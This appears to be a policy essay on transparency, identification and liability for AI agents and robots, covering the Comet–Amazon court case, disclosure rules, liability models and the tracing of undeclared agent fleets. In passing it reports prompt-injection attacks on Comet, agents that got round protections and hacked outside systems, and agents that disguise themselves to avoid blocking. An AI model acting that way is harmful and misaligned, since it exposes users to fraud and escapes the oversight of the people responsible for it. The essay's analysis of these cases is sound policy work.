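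The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, supported Perplexity's appeal with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that Congress passed the CFAA to punish people who break into computers. If website owners could use the law against any tool they disliked, they could also forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. Companies would use this power against their competitors. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon. Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across shops. EFF cites an estimate that obstacles to comparing air fares have cost travellers $7.3 billion a year.

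On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which the law firm WSGR describes. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then makes the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

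The judges also read the law narrowly because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser. Amazon argued as evidence of harm that the assistant might miss the best price, which the judges considered weak and abstract, and they found its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

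The ruling leaves a great deal open. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They did not decide whether Amazon could win under contract or tort law, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. The result might also differ for an agent that acts more independently, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The second case could matter to OpenAI, because ChatGPT Agent browses from a computer that OpenAI hosts. The judges also did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity won because it had not "accessed" Amazon, and the ruling does not give it a right to pass its assistant off as Chrome.

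If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor, fears that people could incur serious legal liability unless they checked the terms of every website they visited (comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). He accepts that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

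On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had just begun blocking Meta's Muse agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

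Staying unidentified gives an agent limited protection, since Amazon recognised Muse anyway. About three weeks later, Meta began to sign some of Muse's requests. A signature would help a shop that wanted to admit Muse, but would also make it easier to block.

### Combining identification with a right of access

The best response to the fear of exclusion is to give agents that identify themselves a right to enter, as the proposed AI AGENT Act would on large platforms. European banking offers a precedent. Budgeting apps used to log in to a customer's bank account with the customer's password, so the bank could not easily tell the app from the customer. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, these apps need authorisation and must identify themselves to the bank. The bank must let them in if the customer agrees, and must tell the regulator if it blocks one on suspicion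 of fraud.

A right of access can be worth little if the access is poor. Financial technology companies complained for years that some banks' connections for apps were slow or unreliable. A shop could admit a rival's agent but show it higher prices or hide the best offers, so the right would have to cover prices and speed as well as entry. Somebody would also have to judge quickly whether a refusal was justified. Amazon may be justified in refusing an agent that stores passwords carelessly, but not in refusing one because it finds cheaper products elsewhere.

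The duty on agents to identify themselves and the duty on platforms to admit them should take effect together. A law that imposed only the first would give Amazon the power to turn agents away, which Perplexity was trying to deny it. Small shops could reasonably keep the right to refuse agents, because a customer who wants to use one can easily shop elsewhere.

Even with a right of access, people who investigate platforms may need to use software that does not identify itself. EFF describes how ProPublica journalists used software that imitated an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white ones. If the software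 had announced itself as a test, Amazon or the hosts could have behaved better during the test. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage such work.

A duty on all software to identify itself could make powerful companies harder to inspect. The obvious remedy is an exemption for good-faith testing, like the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose for people who test AI systems. The companies under investigation should not decide who qualifies.

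### Details that help attackers

Security engineers who object to openness point out that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. A published description of a robot's sensors could show a burglar how to avoid them, and an agent's published instructions could help a fraudster write a message that overrides them.

Published reports on Comet's weaknesses gave customers a good reason to be careful, but they also showed criminals which tricks worked. Kaba cites a report in The Hacker News about "CometJacking", in which a single click on a malicious link could make the assistant steal data. He also cites tests by the security company Guardio and by Brave, which makes a competing browser. In one test, Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked its user for bank login details.

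Security researchers and software makers have dealt with this conflict for decades through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. It reported in 2020 that makers fixed 97.7% of the flaws within its deadline. Since 2025 it has also named the affected product about a week after telling the maker, while withholding the technical details.

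Secrecy without a deadline has a worse record. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use it for spying. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which used the code, spread to more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. Publishing the code did great harm, but far fewer computers would have been vulnerable if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it.

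AI agents and robots may need longer disclosure deadlines than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a program by rewriting a few lines, but a model trained to resist one malicious message may still follow a reworded version, and the owner of a household robot may never install an update. These problems are a reason to withhold working examples of an attack for longer, but a poor reason to keep the flaw from an examiner, who can press the developer to fix it.

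A workable division between the two audiences might be:

| Information | Independent examiners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs the machine, and how to have it stopped | At once | At once |
| That a product has a serious flaw | At once | Within days |
| How to exploit the flaw | At once | After a fix or a deadline |
| Source code and the settings that trigger an alarm | In confidence | Usually never |

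Examiners can leak information too, so they should get the most dangerous details only if the examination requires them. But the security objection hardly applies to a delivery robot's number plate or a notice that a caller is a machine, because a hacker gains almost nothing from either.

### Trade secrets and the cost of compliance

Companies also say that openness would give competitors their work. Information generally counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. A method for training a better model can easily meet that test, but the accounts of street crashes that Tesla has kept out of public reports can hardly meet it. Trade secrecy is mainly an argument for limiting what the public may see, because an examiner working in confidence can see a real secret without destroying its value.

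A company that has to disclose every bad result from its internal tests may decide to run fewer tests. Lawmakers can counter this by specifying which tests a developer must run, so that skipping one is a violation.

Cost is a more serious objection for small operators. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took more than half a year's work for one person. Anthropic can easily afford that, but a similar examination might cost a two-person company more than its product earns. Strict rules can therefore protect the largest companies from competition. EFF similarly warns that, under the hacking laws, only "the well-resourced, the reckless, and the ignorant" would risk offering new browsing tools. Hobbyists may be even more easily deterred, because they earn nothing from their agents.

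The usual reply is that duties should increase with the possible harm. Anyone who runs an agent that deals with strangers might have to provide a notice and a working contact address, which cost almost nothing. Operators whose agents spend other people's money, or whose robots use public streets, would also have to keep logs. Only developers of the most powerful models would have to pay for independent audits, as Illinois will require from 2028.

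An operator's size, however, is a poor guide to the harm its agent can do. An exemption for hobbyists would have exempted crabby-rathbun. It makes more sense to base the lighter duties on what an agent can do. An agent that can publish under its own account should come with a way to reach its operator, whatever the operator's size. The contact could be a forwarding address run by the website where the agent publishes, so a hobbyist would not have to publish a name. Companies that host agents could provide logs and identifiers as standard, which would spare each small customer the cost of building them.

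### Which kinds of openness the objections rule out

Cost is the only objection that applies to every kind of openness, because somebody has to write even the simplest notice and check that it is true. But the cost of a notice or a number plate is so small that it is hardly a decisive reason against requiring one.

The surveillance objection applies to any system that can be used to trace what private individuals do, including a pseudonymous one if the courts cannot be trusted. It has little force against naming the company that runs a delivery robot, and none against asking a police force what its machines can do. The fear of exclusion is a reason not to make agents identify themselves to platforms that may refuse them at will. A right of access, with an exemption for people who test the platforms, would address most of that fear. Security and trade secrecy are good reasons to withhold some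 of what an examiner sees from the public, but not to prevent the examination.

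## The case for relying on liability

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man down and breaks his wrist. He needs someone to pay for his treatment and lost wages, and a description of the robot's software will not get him that money. People who would rely on liability want developers or operators to pay for the harm their machines cause, but to decide for themselves how much to record and reveal. A company that expects to pay for every injury has its own reason to look for faults, so outsiders would not need to understand the machine.

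### Seeing a system without being able to change it

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption that people who can see into a system can therefore govern it. Several of the ten limits of transparency they list apply directly to AI agents and robots. Disclosure often works by shaming those responsible, which fails if they can tolerate the shame. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have so far resisted demands for transparency. If an abuse continues after it is disclosed, the public may become more cynical.

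People can also inspect a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the software could not say exactly where the fault lay. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone reads its published code. An organisation that has to open its records can release so many that nobody finds the incriminating ones.

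Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to seek out information about a system, interpret it and decide what matters. If a landlord's AI agent wrongly turned someone down for a flat, that person would have to investigate the agent while looking for somewhere to live. *Transparent to whom* similarly argues that accountability for algorithms requires a critical audience, which publishing a document does not create.

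These objections count most against notices and public registers, which rely on ordinary people to act on what they learn. Independent examiners have more skill and time, and they can prove a failure like the photo app's without finding its cause.

Ananny and Crawford suggest studying the people and institutions around an algorithm along with its code, and they ask whether anyone should build a system that nobody understands well enough. They do not propose liability, but their point about power is a good argument for it, because a court can take money from a company that does not respond to shame. Their point about the burden on individuals supports it less, because an injured person still has to find a lawyer and prove a claim.

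### Who would have to pay

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for liability at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. He said that an agent is a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

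Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A victim would need evidence of what the developer knew, and the company holds most of that evidence. Hawley's plan would depend heavily on someone being able to inspect the company's records. Unless courts also treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, the plan could discourage testing, because a developer that never looks for a danger can say it did not know of one.

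Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law could already address much of the harm from AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and state tort law, under which people sue for injuries and other losses, has adapted to new technologies for centuries. He was more doubtful about criminal law, because hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, who would then pay for harm their agents caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody would have to prove what the developer knew or what the agent "intended".

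Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China rather than liability, although liability leaves design decisions to companies and so might be expected to appeal to opponents of detailed regulation. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", but nobody can sue over a moral commitment.

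Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, states on its website that under existing law organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". A business that plugs another company's agent into its systems therefore cannot put all the blame on the supplier. On 8 October 2026 Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, added that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

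The UK ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. It had not penalised anyone or found anyone in breach (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also asked businesses for evidence on how they log agents' actions and on who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Even when a regulator has made clear that organisations are responsible, it needs records to find out whether they complied.

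Lawmakers also have to decide how to divide liability between developers and operators. In accidents caused by aircraft autopilots, American courts have generally held the airline liable and rarely the manufacturer, partly because pilots have a duty to watch the system and override it. But a shop that puts an agent on its website cannot watch every conversation. If only the shop were liable, the developer, who can fix the model, would have much less reason to do so.

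### What an operator would spend on care

Suppose a company's delivery robots injure ten people a year, and each injury costs the victim €10,000. The company could make the robots slow down near pedestrians, or slow them down and also fit better sensors. Its yearly costs would depend on the rule:

| | No precautions | Slower robots | Slower robots with better sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | €0 | €25,000 | €50,000 |
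| Injuries | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Harm to victims | €100,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Company's cost under strict liability | €100,000 | €65,000 | €70,000 |
| Company's cost under negligence | €100,000 | €25,000 | €50,000 |
| Strict liability, one victim in five identifies the company | €20,000 | €33,000 | €54,000 |
| Negligence, one victim in five identifies the company | €20,000 | €25,000 | €50,000 |

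Slowing the robots down gives the company and the public the lowest combined cost, €65,000 for precautions and injuries. The sensors would prevent another €20,000 of harm but cost €25,000.

Under strict liability the company pays for every injury, so it bears the total cost and slows the robots down. Under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court expects slower robots, a company that slows them spends €25,000 and owes nothing for the four injuries that still happen. The company takes the same care under both rules, but under negligence the four victims bear the €40,000 cost of those injuries.

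A court applying negligence also has to know what care was possible and whether the company took it. Suppose testing each software update costs €5,000 a year and prevents one more injury, but a court cannot tell whether the company did the testing. Under strict liability the company would still test, because it would save €10,000 in compensation, whereas under negligence it would gain nothing by testing. The best argument for using strict liability in place of inspection is that it makes the company act on knowledge that outsiders lack.

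Strict liability can also drive harmful machines off the market. If the slower robots bring in €50,000 a year, they make a profit of €25,000 under negligence and a loss of €15,000 under strict liability. Their removal would be a good result unless they had replaced something worse. A strict rule for robots and a lenient one for human drivers could keep human-driven vehicles on the road even where they are more dangerous.

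If only one injured person in five can find out whose robot it was, a company that takes no precautions pays €20,000 a year. Slowing the robots down would cost it more under either rule, so it does nothing, and eight of the ten people it injures receive no compensation. With these figures, strict liability makes the company slow its robots only if more than about 42% of victims can identify it. Under negligence, the threshold is only 25%, because a careful company owes no compensation, but victims must also be able to prove carelessness.

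A court could in theory award five times the harm to make up for the victims who never sue. But a small operator might be unable to pay, and a bigger penalty would give operators more reason to hide. Even without the larger award, a readable plate on every robot in this example would raise the company's lowest possible yearly cost under strict liability from €20,000 to €65,000, so a company free to decide how much to reveal would leave the plate off.

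### When nobody can tell whose agent it was

A robot that hits somebody is usually still there afterwards, but a software agent that causes harm may no longer exist. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine somebody in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The agent that authorised this identified itself as a version of Anthropic's Claude, but nobody will claim it, and the open-source agents are gone.

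A court cannot judge whether anyone was careless until it knows which agent acted and who sent it. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, so even people with good intentions would prefer their agents to be hard to trace.

A technical identifier that links each agent to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, would solve part of the problem. They think the law also needs a way to act on agents themselves. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, the law would punish the employee, because the company might have had no way to foresee or prevent it. Similarly, an agent makes many decisions that its user never considers, and fining users cannot make them prevent what they could not have foreseen.

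To penalize agents, the law has to identify which ones share the same goals, which the paper calls "thick" identity. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna deters nobody. If each twin is content when either one gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Copies of an agent might resemble either pair of twins, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

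### Registered companies run by AI agents

The paper's solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. A managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as to inspect a network's settings without changing them or to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the key or a permission as the company's act. A business dealing with an agent would check its signature against a national registry. After an accident, investigators could trace the permissions back to the company and its owner.

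Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would also solve the problem of the twins, without anyone having to count agents or read their goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. A managing agent that gave wide powers to an agent with different aims could lose everything, so it would share control only with agents it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. Each surviving A-corp would therefore be controlled by agents with roughly the same goals. A court that fined it would take resources those agents needed, which would give them a reason to obey the law.

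This part of the proposal is speculative and conflicts with Kun's view that a sanction must reach a responsible party behind the AI. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. The simulation is some evidence that models respond to penalties they are told about, but much weaker evidence that a swarm of agents would organise itself into a law-abiding company. Bankruptcy also removes a badly run A-corp only after it has lost its money, perhaps because it injured people, whom it can then no longer compensate.

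Owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had invested, so somebody could put €1,000 into one whose agents could do €1 million of damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud, and that limited liability does not protect owners who order wrongdoing. They would accept unlimited liability if these rules proved inadequate. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would protect victims more reliably, because victims would not have to win a second legal argument against the owner.

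Some people would set up A-corps voluntarily, since lenders and suppliers prefer customers they can sue. But Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian does not choose which company's vehicle hits them, so they cannot insist on a registered one. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. A money launderer and a client may both want secrecy, and even an honest business may avoid checking because checks cost money and it can later say it did not know.

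They conclude that the law should eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving. The business would not ordinarily learn the owner's name, just as a shop that accepts a bank card need not know who holds it. But they also want the ownership of A-corps to be on public record, so a business could presumably look the name up. Their proposal to make liability work therefore requires a register, verifiable credentials and a permanent record of who authorised what, and it raises the same privacy problem as other identifiers.

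### Where liability still needs inspection

Liability can replace most inspection where the damage is obvious, money can compensate for it, and the victim knows whom to sue. If a well-funded company's robot dents a parked car, then under strict liability the car's owner needs only the robot's number plate and proof that it caused the dent. The court does not need the source code, and inspecting every robot in advance might cost more than repairing the dents.

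However, people cannot sue over harm they have not discovered. A job applicant may never learn that an agent rejected her because of her age, and the owners of DJI's vacuum cleaners could not have known that a stranger could look into their homes. Without examiners or samples of logs to reveal such faults, the company responsible never has to pay damages.

Even under strict liability, the victim has to show that the machine caused the harm, which often requires the operator's records. Shi and DiFranzo found that technical documents about agents usually describe such records, but an operator that isn't required to keep them may choose not to. Courts can discourage this by holding missing evidence against the company. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. The directive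 covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth €10 million loses no more in a €10 billion disaster than in a €10 million one. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but an insurer would probably want to examine the machine before setting a price, and the public might never see the insurer's findings. For disasters that no insurer could cover, someone has to examine the machine before it is used.

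Governments are even harder to sue. American law bars most claims for damages over combat abroad, so the families of the children killed in Minab have little chance of suing to obtain the findings the Pentagon has withheld.

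## Do operators disclose, and can those who hide be found?

A law forcing the companies behind AI agents to publish what outsiders need would add little except paperwork if they already publish it, and would bind only the honest operators if nobody can find those who hide. The case for such a law is therefore strong only if companies withhold this information when disclosure is voluntary, publish it when the law requires it, and risk getting caught if they don't. Researchers have measured voluntary disclosure fairly carefully, but they know much less about compliance and hardly anything about how often concealment works.

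### What companies publish about their agents

The fullest count covers the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues used AI search tools to collect 95 candidates, then kept the general-purpose agents that people could use without programming skills. A product also had to be prominent, for example by attracting at least 10,000 online searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list contains 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser, phone or computer, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

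Seven authors filled in 45 entries for each product, using only information public by the end of 2025. Each author handled the same entries for every product to keep the standard consistent, and someone else reviewed each entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and resolved these through discussion. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

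Eight of the 45 entries concern safety, such as whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent. Across all the products, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the others, so companies readily write about other aspects of their products.

| Kind of product | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
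| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety entries, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the agent developer Manus had the fewest, with one each. The developers of 25 of the 30 products had published no results from their own safety tests. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents came with a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some of the other developers may have tested only the underlying model. Programmes for reporting security flaws were more common than published test results, covering 18 of the products.

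An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information about a safeguard. They recorded confirmed absences separately. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results to itself, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. A safeguard that customers don't know about still protects people, but customers cannot consider it when choosing between agents.

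Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. Their figures support the first conclusion well, but cannot show whether companies would disclose the missing information if the law required it.

### Scores for the companies behind the models

Most of these agents run on models from a few large developers, which have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the 2025 average as 41. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once people start using the models.

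The fall partly reflects a harder test, with several indicators made stricter and new ones added. Four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, had also never taken part before. But new entrants cannot explain why Meta dropped from 60 to 31 or why Mistral, a French developer, dropped from 55 to 18. Stricter questions may not fully explain those drops either, since IBM faced the same questions and came top.

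Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This matters more to the argument over compulsion than the average score does, because it suggests that customers and investors do not reward openness enough to make it normal, and that an open company can stop being open with little consequence. Outside pressure can help for a while. In the 2024 round, when the researchers asked developers to file reports, the average company disclosed information on about 17 indicators that it had never made public. A year later, the average score was only a few points above its 2023 level.

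### What happened when New York City made disclosure compulsory

New York City offers the best evidence on whether a legal duty does better. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions to have them independently audited every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post the audit online and notify applicants. The law is about hiring software in general, much of which is simpler than an AI agent, but its requirements closely resemble those that people propose for agents.

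In the autumn of 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers for an audit and a notice (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They searched as a keen job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer.

| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. When the researchers wrote to the employers, two supplied audits that the trained student searchers had missed.

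The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. One employer may therefore have to publish an audit while another using identical software does not. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the test. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, may have emailed its notice to applicants, may have persuaded itself that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

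The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, so nobody can calculate the compliance rate. This is a flaw in how the city wrote the law, and other laws could repeat it. If a rule covered only "high-risk" agents and let operators decide whether theirs qualified, the public couldn't tell an honest exemption from an evasion.

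Employers also had a reason not to post bad results. American regulators often treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Local Law 144 does not forbid such results, but an employer that posts them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The fine for posting nothing is $500 to $1,500 a day, which may be much less than the cost of losing a lawsuit.

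The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 80%, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit with two poor results before the students began their search. This does not prove that employers hid bad audits on a large scale, but an applicant who read only the published ones might well think hiring software is fairer than it is.

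### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the main figures. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools, staff directed only three correctly.

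The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Complaints could not make up for this, because people are least likely to complain about the employers that hide the software most completely.

The gap between finding one problem and finding 17 is still mildly encouraging for supporters of mandatory disclosure. The companies were the same, so the difference came from how hard the inspectors looked, and the city could have found more problems without new technology. The city could also require employers to file their audits in one public place, which the law does not do, and give them less leeway to decide whether the law covers them.

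The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August on a further state audit, which criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could be because agencies have become more honest or because they have bought more software. The Dutch register of government algorithms also showed how much such lists can leave out.

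Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2026. One should be easier to make, because anyone can start a conversation with a company's chatbot and see whether a notice appears, whereas a student cannot watch an employer's software rank applications. Some cases would still be unclear, since a provider can argue that its system is obviously a machine and needs no notice.

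### Agents that do not announce themselves

Websites have to deal with agents whose operators tell them nothing. By the end of 2025, the developers of only seven of the 30 indexed products had published the stable descriptions and internet addresses that let a site recognise their agents. Six products looked to websites like an ordinary person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though Meta has since begun to sign some of Muse's. For 16 products, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement of how the agent is supposed to behave on other people's websites.

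Some developers treat concealment as a selling point. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems meant to stop bots and browse "like a human". Perplexity would not let its Comet assistant identify itself to Amazon. These are registered companies with public products, so a law requiring identification could be enforced against them. Enforcing it against someone running a private copy of an open-source program would be much harder.

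Nobody has a reliable figure for how much web traffic comes from undeclared agents, because a site can count only the ones it recognises. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported 20 to 25 million declared requests a day from Perplexity and another 3 to 6 million that it believed Perplexity had disguised. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and Perplexity wants to avoid being blocked, so neither is impartial. If the two can disagree over millions of requests a day, a small shop is unlikely to be able to tell whose agent has visited its site.

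The shop may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Puzzles used to be the standard test, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, reported software that solved every picture puzzle in a widely used version of Google's test. Large companies now look for patterns in how a visitor behaves, and Amazon recognised both Comet and Muse although neither identified itself as an agent. A rich company can therefore catch some agents, but we can't tell from these cases how many others Amazon missed.

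Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes if most visitors are human. Suppose a site has a million visits, 1% of them from undeclared agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging 1% of the people:

- Agents flagged: 10,000 × 90% = 9,000
- People flagged: 990,000 × 1% = 9,900

More than half of the visitors the detector flags are people. A site that blocked every flagged visitor would turn away 9,900 human customers along with 9,000 agents, some of which were shopping on customers' behalf. Punishing anyone under a bill against stealth bots, such as H.R. 9915 in the US Congress, would require better evidence than this.

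### A fleet traced to Tencent

Outsiders can sometimes trace agents that nobody has declared. On 4 October 2026, Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, published a first report on a fleet of agents that was still running. Since 28 September the agents had been trying to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. Most of their questions were harmless, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced the agents to the cloud platform of Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals.

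Two days after the full report of 14 October, Tencent acknowledged the agents. It said it had used them to evaluate other companies' models, that they had browsed the web in unintended ways, and that it was tightening its monitoring. This appears to be the first time a major Chinese company has admitted to such an incident, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The researchers went from observing a running fleet to obtaining a public admission in under three weeks, without the power to compel anyone to cooperate.

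A cloud platform rents computers to many customers, so identifying the platform does not show who gave the agents their task. The researchers saw signs pointing to Tencent's AI unit, Hunyuan, and their report cited a person at Tencent familiar with the matter who said one of its teams was testing other companies' models, according to The Beijing News. Without that person and the later statement, outsiders would have had only a well-founded suspicion.

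The agents' statements about their own identity were of little use. Some said they were Claude, Anthropic's model, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. A law that requires an agent to identify itself when asked would have limited value if the agent can't identify itself correctly. This is a good argument for having the operator attach the identification instead.

How far can one generalise from this success? Сизов reports that researchers have found much of this kind of activity easy to spot, because the agents tend to use the same techniques and hardly try to hide. An operator who was trying to hide would be harder to find. The known cases also differ in how far the trail led:

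| Agent | Who noticed it | What they could establish | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Amazon | The product and its developer | Perplexity, in court |
| Muse | Amazon | The product and its developer | Meta, in public |
| The Amap fleet | Independent researchers | The cloud platform and the likely company | Tencent, in public |
| Crabby-rathbun | Scott Shambaugh | That it was a machine, and what it did on GitHub | An operator who is still anonymous |

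Three of the four trails led to large companies, which have products to sell and reputations to protect. The fourth led to a private individual but did not reveal a name. Compulsory disclosure would bind large companies that would prefer to say nothing, and those companies run the agents that most people meet. On this small sample, the claim that compulsion binds only honest operators is too strong.

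### Limits that apply to every visitor

A website can protect itself without knowing who is visiting by limiting what any visitor can do. A ticket seller might allow four tickets per payment card, and a forum might hold back the first posts from any new account. The same limit applies to a person, a declared agent and a disguised one, so an operator gains nothing by hiding. The spending caps that the *Know Your Agent* briefing recommended are limits of this kind.

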